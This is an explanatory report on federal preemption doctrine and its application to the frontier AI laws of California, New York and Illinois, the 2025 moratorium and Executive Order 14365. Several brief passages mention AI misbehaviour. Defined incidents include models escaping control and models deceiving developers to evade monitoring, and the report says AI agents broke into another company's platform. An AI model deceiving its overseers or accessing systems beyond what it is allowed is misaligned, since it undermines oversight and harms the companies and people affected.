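# Federal preemption of state AI laws and exemptions for compliant developers

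## How federal law displaces state law, and which state rules are at stake

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It rests on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, which makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and requires state judges to follow it even where state law differs. Preemption shapes the rules for most large American industries, including drugs, banking, air travel and car safety. Since 2025, Congress and the White House have tried to extend it to artificial intelligence. Several proposals would also free AI developers from state rules, or from liability, if they meet a federal standard or report to a federal body.

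Congress has enacted no law that creates broad authority over the development or use of AI, according to a Congressional Research Service summary that appears in The Weaker Party's *From CRS* (2026). But California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Democrats then won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and take control in January 2027. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate.

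The arguments over preemption long predate AI, and the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023), a primer for legislators, summarizes the usual ones. Supporters want one set of rules for firms that sell nationwide, and they trust expert federal agencies over local juries. Opponents answer that states can try different policies and are closer to voters, and that lawsuits under state law deter and compensate for harms that no agency foresaw.

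### Express and implied preemption

Express preemption occurs when Congress states in a statute that federal law displaces state law. In 1978, for example, Congress barred states from enacting laws related to an airline's prices, routes or services. Implied preemption occurs when a court infers displacement from what Congress did, and its two types are field preemption and conflict preemption.

Field preemption occurs when federal regulation is so pervasive, or the federal interest so dominant, that it leaves states no room to regulate. For example, states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, even with rules that would support the federal ones. Conflict preemption occurs when a company cannot obey both laws, or when the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. In the standard hypothetical example of the first kind, no avocado could be sold legally under both a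 federal ban on avocados with more than 7% oil and a state ban on avocados with less than 8%. In a 2000 case of the second kind, the Supreme Court found that Massachusetts had interfered with the measured sanctions Congress had chosen for Burma by restricting state purchases from companies that did business there.

Judges decide whether federal law preempts state law based on Congress's purpose, which they look for mainly in the statute's text, so small differences in wording determine which state laws are preempted. The Congressional Research Service traced how the Supreme Court has interpreted several phrases common in preemption clauses.

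| Words in the federal statute | State rule that fell | State rule that survived |
|---|---|---|
| "related to" a price, route or service (trucking) | A duty to ship tobacco only with carriers that verify the recipient | Claims over the storage and disposal of a towed car |
| "covering the subject matter" (railroad safety) | Claims that a train went too fast | Claims that a crossing lacked adequate warning devices |
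| "in addition to, or different than" (meat inspection) | Extra California slaughterhouse rules, although plants could obey both sets | Duties that match the federal ones, under similar clauses for pesticides and medical devices |
| "law or regulation" (boat safety) | State boat standards that differ from the federal ones | Claims for damages under the common law, the rules that judges develop in deciding lawsuits |

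Implied preemption has a weaker basis in AI because Congress has enacted no general scheme from which a court could infer that it meant to occupy the field. The Supreme Court has refused to infer this even from some detailed schemes. It has also become somewhat less receptive to the argument that a state law is preempted because it obstructs federal objectives. Justice Thomas rejects that argument outright, and Justice Gorsuch has joined him in asking the Court to abandon it, though theirs was still a minority view in 2023. Developers who want relief from state law therefore need Congress to provide it expressly by statute.

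A state defending its law can invoke the presumption against preemption, though how much this helps is uncertain. In a 1947 case on grain warehouses, the Supreme Court said it would not read a federal statute to displace the states' police powers, their general authority over health, safety and welfare, unless that was the "clear and manifest purpose of Congress." The Court has applied this presumption in some cases and ignored it in others. In 2016 it suggested that the presumption does not apply where a statute has an express preemption clause. Several federal appeals courts have treated that suggestion as a rule, while one still applies the presumption in areas that states have historically regulated. The Court has also withheld the presumption in maritime commerce because federal regulation there has a long history, but later applied it to drug labels, although federal agencies had overseen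 them for more than a century. In a dispute over an AI law, a challenger could argue that frontier models are new, and the state could argue that fraud, injury and public safety have long been subjects of state law.

### Ceilings, floors and savings clauses

A preempting statute can set a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more than federal law does, or a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force. The meat inspection clause sets a ceiling. The federal statute on electronic fund transfers sets a floor, because a state law that gives consumers more protection counts as consistent with it.

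The FRONTIER Act, a bill to replace state frontier AI laws with a federal standard, may be narrowed. Lau and colleagues relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, its Democratic co-author, is reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not signed on to the change.

Courts sometimes treat a federal rule as a ceiling on state requirements even when Congress did not plainly make it one. In 2000 the Supreme Court held that a driver could not sue Honda for leaving out an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint and the lawsuit would defeat that choice. In 2011 it allowed a similar suit against Mazda over a rear seatbelt, because giving carmakers a choice in that case served no significant federal objective. A federal AI law that let developers design their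 own safety plans would raise the same question, which a careful drafter would answer in the text.

Drafters usually try to preserve state law with a savings clause, which lists the state powers a statute leaves alone. Some of these clauses keep whole categories of state law. Others provide that obeying the federal rule does not excuse a firm from liability under state law. The statute in the Honda case had a clause of this second type, which helped persuade the Court that Congress had not expressly barred the driver's suit. The suit still failed on implied preemption, where the Court gave the clause no special weight.

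A savings clause preserved a state-law claim in the Supreme Court's *Montgomery v. Caribe Transport II, LLC* (2026), but only after years of litigation over what the clause meant. Shawn Montgomery lost a leg when a truck struck his parked tractor-trailer in Illinois. He sued, among others, the broker that had hired the trucking company, arguing that the broker knew or should have known of the company's poor federal safety rating. Federal law bars state rules related to the prices, routes and services of truckers and brokers, but Congress added that the ban does not limit a state's power to regulate safety "with respect to motor vehicles." The justices held unanimously that a negligent-hiring suit is an exercise of that authority. Justice Kavanaugh agreed but thought the case closer than the opinion suggested, since two appeals courts had gone the other way.

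### Who can preempt, and what Congress may not do

Federal agencies, like Congress, can preempt state law, but only with power that Congress gave them. *An Introduction to Federal Preemption* (2017), a guide from the legal advocacy group Better Balance, quotes the Supreme Court's statement that an agency "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. An executive order likewise needs a basis in a statute or in the president's own constitutional powers. In *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray doubted for similar reasons that President Trump's December 2025 order against state AI laws would succeed in court.

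Where the power exists, a single agency decision can be enough to displace state law. John Durnell, the plaintiff in *Monsanto Co. v. Durnell* (2026), used the weedkiller Roundup for about 20 years and developed non-Hodgkin's lymphoma. A Missouri jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label carried no cancer warning. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved that label, had repeatedly concluded that the active ingredient was not likely to cause cancer, and did not allow the company to change the text without permission. Congress had prohibited states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" the federal ones. The Supreme Court held, 7–2, that the EPA's approval was itself a federal requirement and that Missouri's duty to warn differed from it, so federal law barred Durnell's claim.

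Justice Jackson, joined by Justice Gorsuch, dissented. She argued that Missouri and Congress required the same thing, a label with adequate warnings, and that the EPA's approval of a particular label added no further requirement. Nearly every court to consider the question had taken the same view. The majority thought her reading was too general because it would let each jury second-guess a decision the EPA had already made.

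The majority also explained why an earlier pesticide case had come out differently. In that case, farmers complained that a product's label made false promises about how well it worked, and their claims survived because the EPA does not review effectiveness when it approves a label. Under a federal AI law with similar wording, a developer would have a strong defense against state lawsuits if a federal body had examined and approved its safety measures. The defense would be much weaker if the body had only received reports, because it would not have decided anything about safety.

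Congress cannot order a state legislature to pass a law or to refrain from passing one, the Supreme Court held in *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018). The case concerned a 1990s federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting but did not make the betting itself a federal crime. New Jersey repealed part of its own betting ban in 2014, the sports leagues sued, and the Court struck down the federal law. Under *Murphy*, a federal provision can preempt state law only if it rests on a power that the Constitution gives Congress and is best read as a rule for private parties, one that gives them a federal right or places a federal restriction on them. The sports betting provision gave private parties no such right and placed no such restriction on them.

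Congress can satisfy this limit even with a statute worded as a command to states. The airline statute is worded that way, but the Supreme Court treats it as giving airlines a right to operate under federal constraints alone. Congress may also let states regulate a subject only if they conform to federal standards, as the Congressional Research Service (2018) explained in its note on the betting case. A statute that only barred states from legislating on AI would invite a challenge, though its defenders could argue that it gives developers a right like the one airlines have. The ban would be easier to defend if the statute also imposed real federal duties on developers.

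### Four kinds of state power over an AI developer

State frontier laws mainly impose disclosure and audit duties, which require a developer to publish its safety plans, report incidents or admit outside examiners. These laws are the most exposed to preemption because they single out AI developers. The "relate to" clause for employee health plans stopped states from demanding certain information about plan benefits, and an equally broad clause for AI could block state disclosure laws. The Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and Trahan proposed in June 2026, would have been narrower. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) described the bill as preempting state regulation "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" for three years while leaving rules on the use and distribution of AI products in place.

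General consumer and criminal laws apply to every business, so a state that enforces its fraud statute against an AI company is not regulating AI itself. Courts tend to find that federal law does not preempt these laws. In 2015 the Supreme Court let state antitrust claims proceed against natural gas pipelines, in a field that federal law otherwise occupied, because the antitrust law was not aimed at gas companies. The Great American AI Act would also have left such laws in force. Their weakness is that they mostly apply after harm has occurred and don't give a state regular information about what a developer is testing.

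An injured person can sue for damages, usually under common law, and such claims can survive even in a field governed by federal law. In 1984 the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages against a nuclear laboratory that had contaminated a worker with plutonium, although nuclear safety is a federal field. Congress had provided no federal remedy, and the Court found it hard to believe that Congress meant to leave injured people without one. Durnell, by contrast, lost his claim because of an express preemption clause. The Court asked what the clause's words covered, regardless of how little remedy that left him.

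Solvency rules and financial-responsibility rules are easy to confuse. A solvency rule requires a firm, such as an insurer, to hold enough capital or reserves to meet its obligations. A financial-responsibility rule requires a firm to prove that it could pay for harm it causes, by buying insurance, posting a bond or, if it has enough assets, getting approval to cover its own losses (self-insurance). A developer with $10 billion in assets and $9 billion in debts is solvent, but it could not pay a $5 billion judgment as well as its debts. A start-up with almost no capital could pay that judgment if it had a $5 billion insurance policy.

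Congress has sometimes left this power with the states while taking others away. The Supreme Court noted that the trucking statute in Montgomery's case allows states to set minimum insurance requirements for carriers. In nuclear power, California could halt new plants until it was satisfied about the disposal of spent fuel, because its reasons were economic and Congress had reserved only radiation safety for federal regulation. Financial-responsibility rules also depend on damages claims surviving, since insurance has no claims to pay if federal law ends the lawsuits. If the lawsuits survive but the firm has neither insurance nor assets, a successful plaintiff may collect little.

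### Four grounds for exempting a firm

Preemption can apply to everyone or favor particular firms. Legislators who exempt only some firms generally rely on one of four grounds.

Exemptions can favor either small or large developers. The state frontier laws put most of their duties on "large" developers, defined by revenue or spending, because a small firm may be unable to bear the cost. Other exemptions favor large developers on the theory that a big company has more to lose and more people watching it.

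Exempting firms based on their track record rewards past conduct and requires somebody to record it. Federal inspectors did this for the trucking company in the Montgomery case, rating it on its drivers' qualifications, hours, maintenance and crashes. Such ratings are informative because there are hundreds of thousands of carriers and crashes are common. The few frontier developers can all have clean records without this showing much about their safety, because the disasters they guard against may never have happened.

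Firms usually qualify for self-insurance by being wealthy. Wealth helps show whether a firm can pay, but it is little evidence of whether the firm is careful, and it can shrink quickly. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost roughly $1 trillion in market value in the days after its chief executive resigned in November 2026, Lau and colleagues report. A regulator that judged ability to pay by share price would have had to reassess Nvidia within the week.

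Most AI proposals use compliance-based exemptions, which relieve a firm of state rules or liability because it meets some other standard or has signed an agreement. Generic drugs show how far-reaching the effects can be. A generic manufacturer may skip the full clinical testing if it shows that its product is equivalent to an approved brand-name drug, and it must then copy the brand's label. The Supreme Court held in 2011 and 2013 that patients could not sue generic makers over missing warnings, because the makers could not add any. Patients who took the brand-name version could still sue.

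Such an exemption can also end up favoring large companies. Justice Thomas joined the majority against Durnell, but he wrote in a separate opinion that EPA registration requires safety studies few companies except a "worldwide chemical conglomerate" can commission, and that broad regulatory powers often protect established firms from new ones. He also doubted whether an agency's decision can be "supreme Law", since the Constitution gives that status to laws that Congress passes.

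## The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois

The FRONTIER Act would replace the frontier AI laws of three states with a federal standard. California's Senate Bill 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect in January 2026. In March 2026, New York rewrote its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* to follow California's wording closely, and the new version takes effect in January 2027. Illinois then adopted Senate Bill 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026 (National Law Review, 2026).

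Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states "in the absence of a comprehensive federal framework," according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Illinois bill drew support from both parties, passing the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, MeriTalk SLG reported.

Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain the reasoning behind this kind of law in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53. Rules written too early may lock in policies that don't work, while waiting may leave the public exposed. Developers also hold much of the relevant expertise. SB 53 therefore lets each developer design its own safety measures, requires it to disclose them and the evidence for them, and gives public bodies some means of checking. John Bailey similarly argues in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute report, that mandatory transparency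 is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The laws share most of their definitions word for word but differ in how much checking they provide for.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the attorney general |
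| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years, with a share of the state's costs | Every year, with a share of the state's costs |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
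| What a federal standard can satisfy | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, frameworks and audits |

### Who must comply

A company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or starts to train, a frontier model. Any later fine-tuning counts toward the computing threshold. The company is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about a new model when it releases one, report critical safety incidents, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers must write a frontier AI framework and disclose their risk assessments.

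The main penalty provisions also apply only to large developers. A smaller frontier developer that hid a critical safety incident would break the law in all three states, but no state's attorney general could fine it under those provisions.

Revenue is also a poor measure of which companies are at the frontier. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, spend most of it on training and still fall below the threshold because it had few customers. SB 53 directs California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, so that "large" covers well-resourced developers. The department can only recommend changes, and the legislature would have to adopt them.

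The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve one of three things:

- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight;
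- a model escaping the control of its developer or user.

This definition would not cover a chatbot that contributed to a hundred separate deaths, because no single incident would be large enough. States would have to deal with such cases through their general consumer laws, and families would have to sue. All three laws leave existing legal remedies intact.

### Frameworks and release reports

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework that covers ten topics, including how it decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does in response, how it protects unreleased model weights from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. California and Illinois require the framework to describe how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires it to describe "in detail" how the developer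 "handles" each one. New York's wording gives the state a better basis for objecting to vague answers.

The duty to comply gives the framework legal force. Major developers had already published frameworks voluntarily, as legislators in California and New York noted in their findings, but could ignore them without penalty. Under these laws, the state attorney general can sue a large developer for violating its own framework.

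Developers write the promises that the state enforces. None of these laws specifies how dangerous a model must be before its developer has to act. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, so the public might not learn about a change until weeks after it took effect.

When a large developer releases a model, it must summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Illinois also requires these summaries in a machine-readable format. The developer may publish the summaries on the day of release. It does not need a state agency's approval to release the model, and agencies have no time to examine the model first.

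A release means making the model available to a third party, so a model that a company uses only internally does not trigger a report. For those models, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk every three months. They can propose another reasonable schedule, which requires the agency's agreement in New York and Illinois but not in California. The summaries stay confidential.

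Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain the redactions where they can and keep the full version for five years. None of the laws gives the state an express right to see that version on request.

### The Illinois audit

Of the three states, only Illinois requires outside audits. From January 2028, every large developer must hire an independent third party each year to audit its compliance with the rules on frameworks, release reports and internal-use assessments. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have experience with experts in frontier model safety and may see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's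 premises and can restrict copying and note-taking.

The auditor must report whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess its internal controls, including whether the senior staff in charge have real authority. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state.

The audit tests whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework, not whether the model is safe. If a developer set a very high bar for deciding that a model could help build a biological weapon, and followed that rule, an auditor could find it fully compliant. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, and Illinois does not license auditors. The state is entitled only to the redacted report, although the act's public-records exemption implies that officials may sometimes hold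 an unredacted one.

California and New York require less. A developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties and disclose at release how involved outside evaluators were. A developer that used no outside evaluators for a model could probably comply by disclosing that.

### Incident reports

The laws list four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury, loss of control of a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such deception.

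Under these laws, a thief could copy the weights of a leading model without the developer having to report it, as long as nobody was hurt. Singer and colleagues note that AI models have already gained unauthorized access to external databases. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into another company's platform. A developer would have to report such an attack only if it injured someone, if it caused more than $1 billion in damage, or if the model had also deceived the developer and shown a materially higher catastrophic risk.

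California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, so a developer cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation. In all three states, if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

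The reports are exempt from public-records laws. The agencies will instead publish yearly summaries of anonymized, combined information, starting in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies qualify as frontier developers that the agencies may find it hard to say anything specific without identifying one. Officials can share individual reports with other agencies, and the California and Illinois laws expressly include the federal government.

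### Whistleblowers and penalties

California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them, or use a contract to silence them, if they have reasonable cause to believe that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the frontier law. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, and in Illinois to the state agency as well. Large developers must also let them report anonymously inside the company, send the person who reported monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

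California gives these employees more help in court. Once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to the retaliation, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. A court can also order the developer to stop retaliating while the case is pending and can award attorney's fees. The Illinois section has no such provisions, but SB 315 extends the state's general whistleblower statute to people who disclose violations of the new law. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, so employees in New York must rely on other laws.

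In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main civil penalties. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, the maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation equals 0.2% of annual revenue, and $3 million equals 0.6%. These amounts would be negligible for the largest developers. The money goes to the state rather than to victims, and none of the three laws requires a developer to carry insurance or show that it could pay for harm.

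### New York's financial regulator

New York's RAISE Act creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The legislature gave no reason for this choice in the act, but two of the department's existing practices may explain it. The department already charges the firms it oversees for the cost of supervision, and its cybersecurity rule requires them to report certain incidents within 72 hours. The RAISE Act applies both practices to AI developers. California and Illinois gave the task to emergency agencies, which prepare for disasters but have less experience supervising companies over many years.

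From January 2027, large developers must have a current disclosure statement on file to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement must name the company, its offices in the state and three contacts. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who owns at least 5% of the developer or has owned that much in the past five years. If either is publicly traded, the statement need only list owners of 50% or more. The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or ownership of the model changes. The state can impose a penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing or false statement.

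This is a registration system, since the office has no express power to refuse a statement on the ground that a developer's models are dangerous. Illinois copied it almost exactly but requires yearly renewal. Ownership lists help officials see who controls a developer, but not whether it could pay a large judgment.

The department must charge large developers for the full cost of running the system in "pro rata shares," but the act does not define how to calculate them. If the office cost $10 million a year and five developers split it equally, each would pay $2 million, more than the maximum penalty for a first violation. Because developers fund the office, it does not depend on the legislature to pay for staff with technical expertise.

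New York's office also has broader rulemaking power than its counterparts. It can adopt any rules needed to implement the act and can consider further reporting requirements, such as post-incident information or sending frameworks directly to the office, if it decides they would help safety and transparency. SB 53 and SB 315 contain no comparable clause. The office could probably ask developers what insurance they carry, since that is a request for information. Its authority to make them buy insurance is much less clear, although the department it belongs to enforces solvency rules on insurers.

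### How far the three laws conflict

A developer can obey all three laws by following the strictest rule on each point, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours, commissioning the Illinois audit, and registering in both New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard because developers release their models nationwide.

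This weakens the argument that state laws on frontier AI are an unworkable patchwork, but the laws could still diverge. New York's office can add requirements, and other states may not copy the same text. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies comparison of state, international and voluntary approaches, finds that US states and foreign governments still disagree on scope and key definitions, and that such details have often held up legislation.

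California and Illinois also wanted to avoid differing local rules within their own borders. California's SB 53 overrides any local rule adopted since the start of 2025 that specifically concerns how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Illinois's SB 315 reserves the regulation of frontier models to the state.

### Federal-equivalence clauses

Each law has a clause that lets developers meet certain state duties by complying with a federal standard. For example, suppose that a federal agency required developers to report critical safety incidents to it within 48 hours. In California, the clause would work as follows:

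1. The Office of Emergency Services decides whether the federal rule qualifies. The rule must be aimed at catastrophic risk, and its reporting requirements must be substantially equivalent to California's or stricter. It does not need to require reports to California. If it qualifies, the office may adopt a regulation designating it.
2. A developer that wants to use the federal rule files a declaration with the office.
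3. As long as the developer follows the federal rule, it counts as complying with California's reporting rule. This continues until the developer withdraws its declaration or the office revokes the designation, which it must do if the federal rule stops qualifying.
4. If the developer breaks the federal rule, it also breaks California law. A developer that took 60 hours to report would violate SB 53, even though California's own deadline is 15 days.

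New York's clause follows the same steps but also requires a developer that uses the federal route to send the state a copy of each report when it sends the report to federal authorities. SB 53 has no such requirement, so if California designated a federal standard, its emergency office might learn of an incident only if the federal government chose to share the report. California could still punish late reports, but it might lack the information it needs to do so.

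The clauses in California and New York cover only incident reporting, so developers would still have to publish frameworks and submit internal-use assessments under state law. The Illinois clause is broader. Compliance with a designated federal standard counts as compliance with "this Act," to the extent that the developer meets the federal standard. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026), reads this as covering frameworks, audits and incident reports. It is somewhat unclear whether a developer could also use the clause to avoid duties that the federal standard does not address, such as whistleblower protection, though the phrase "to the extent" suggests that it could not.

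Illinois sets stricter conditions for designating a federal standard. The standard must address catastrophic risk in ways substantially equivalent to SB 315, and it must itself require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A federal law that required only incident reports would therefore not qualify, even for incident reporting. The Illinois agency also has less discretion, because it "shall" designate federal standards that meet the conditions, whereas the agencies in California and New York "may" do so.

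A federal rule could qualify in one state but not in another. For example, a seven-day reporting deadline would be stricter than California's 15 days but looser than the 72 hours in New York and Illinois, so New York would have good grounds to reject it.

California and New York can designate federal guidance as well as binding federal law. If either state designated voluntary guidelines that a federal agency had no power to enforce, a developer that elected to follow them would violate state law by breaching them. Voluntary guidance would be unlikely to qualify in Illinois, because the federal document must require audits.

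Morrison Foerster's September 2026 analysis treated the designation of a federal standard as a future step. Only California's clause is in force, since the New York and Illinois laws do not take effect until January 2027.

### Effect on implied preemption

These clauses make it harder to argue that federal law impliedly preempts the state laws. Once a state designates a federal reporting rule, a developer can comply with both state and federal law by following that rule, and the state's deadline no longer interferes with it, so a court would find little conflict. For this reason, Morrison Foerster calls the clauses a possible "safety valve." The firm also suggests that they may affect whether Congress thinks it needs to preempt state law expressly.

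The protection depends on designation, which the agencies in California and New York could refuse, and it covers only some duties in those states. For example, if Congress deliberately let developers choose between publishing a safety plan and submitting to confidential federal review, a developer could argue, as Honda did over airbags, that a state duty to publish a framework took away that choice. The reporting clause would not rebut that argument. The clauses would also help little against field preemption, which can bar even state rules that match the federal ones.

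State penalties for breaking a federal rule could create a new dispute. In 2001, the Supreme Court barred lawsuits under state law over false statements to the Food and Drug Administration, because the agency needed freedom to decide how to handle fraud against it. A developer could cite that case if a state fined it for reporting late to a federal agency. The state would reply that the developer had chosen the federal route and could have kept reporting under state rules.

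An express preemption provision that covered these laws would override all of the clauses. SB 53 expressly does not apply "to the extent that it is preempted by federal law" or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. The federal government could therefore use a contract to set aside some of California's rules for a particular developer, even without a new statute.

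## The 2025 moratorium and the executive order: blocking state laws without a federal standard

The first federal attempts to displace state AI laws offered no federal rules to replace them. Republicans in Congress tried twice in 2025 to suspend state enforcement. After both attempts failed, President Trump issued an executive order, and his administration has since pursued the same goal through lawsuits, a proposed agency statement and a letter to a state legislator.

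### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed a large tax and spending bill that contained a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. States and local governments could not have enforced any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems in interstate commerce. The bill exempted laws that eased the deployment of AI and general laws that treated AI like other technology. It would have required nothing of developers in return. California could still have passed SB 53 but could not have enforced it until 2035, and no federal agency would have collected safety frameworks or incident reports in the meantime.

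This version was a bare command to the states, which left it open to a challenge under the 2018 betting case.

Senate Republicans, led by Ted Cruz of Texas, rewrote the ban as a condition on broadband money. They were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority but allows only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. States would have had to suspend their AI laws to get a share of $500 million in new money for the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, which pays to extend high-speed internet.

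Members of both parties opposed the moratorium. Seventeen Republican governors wrote to congressional leaders against it on June 27, 2025, according to *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026), a filing by a privacy advocacy group. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was instrumental in stopping the moratorium, the AP reported. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

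The industry's main argument was cost. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, estimated that preempting state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends on the association's own assumption about how much state laws slow adoption.

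Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defense bill, which often carries unrelated provisions. In late November, 36 state attorneys general and a coalition of about 300 state policymakers wrote to Congress to object. Republican leaders had dropped the idea by December 3.

### How Executive Order 14365 works

Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, on December 11, 2025. He argued that 50 sets of state rules burden companies, especially start-ups. He also argued that some states force developers to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate beyond their borders. The order calls for a "minimally burdensome national standard" but does not set one. It instructs federal agencies and imposes no duty on any developer.

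Trump gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose sole job is to challenge state AI laws in court. Only a judge can block a state law, so the task force must argue that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful.

The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and laws that may compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment. The second category could include the frontier laws, because they mostly require publishing and reporting.

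Listed states are to lose access to BEAD "non-deployment" funds, the money left after a state has paid to build its networks, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law." That qualification matters because Congress created the program in 2021 without any condition about AI laws. Other agencies must consider attaching similar terms to their discretionary grants. If California accepted a three-year grant on those terms, it would have to agree not to enforce a listed law for three years.

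Only one part of the order contemplates a federal duty on developers. After the Commerce Department publishes its list, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone and broadcasting networks, has 90 days to begin considering a reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. It is doubtful that Congress has given the FCC such power over AI developers. In a 1986 case about the FCC, the Supreme Court said that agencies have only the powers Congress gives them.

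Trump also asked his advisers to draft legislation, which must not preempt otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, data center infrastructure or the state's own use of AI. These exceptions do not limit the task force or the grant conditions, although the White House has said it would not target state laws that protect children and consumers or prevent fraud.

By June 2026 the White House had given no sign of withholding money from a state or taking one to court under the order, according to an AP story published by ABC News, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026). But the Justice Department had joined a company's lawsuit against Colorado in April. The order did not obviously deter state legislators. EPIC counted about 1,200 state AI bills in 2025 and about 1,400 in the first part of 2026.

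### The March 2026 legislative framework

In recommendations to Congress published on March 20, 2026, the White House said states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development," penalize developers for a third party's unlawful use of their products, or unduly burden the use of AI for activities that would be legal without it. States would keep their general laws on fraud and consumer protection, their authority over where data centers are built, and control of their own purchases.

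The rule on third parties could matter as much as the rule on development. If the third-party rule extended to damages suits, victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI model might have no claim against the developer, and the developer would have less reason to insure against such attacks.

The principles AP listed covered children, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and education. Brendan Steinhauser, who leads The Alliance for Secure AI, told AP that the framework did too little about the technology's risks. House Republican leaders endorsed the framework immediately, but a bill based on it would have needed Democratic votes in the Senate.

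### The Federal Trade Commission's theory

Trump had also ordered the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, to explain when its ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs." The deadline was in March 2026. The FTC (2026) voted 2–0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement.

The FTC bases its argument on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive practices. It reasons that AI companies lead customers to believe their systems try to answer as accurately as they can. A company that secretly steers its model toward another goal therefore deceives them, even if it does so to comply with state law. A state law requiring such deception would conflict with Section 5, and the FTC says that a law like Colorado's is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory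 scheme."

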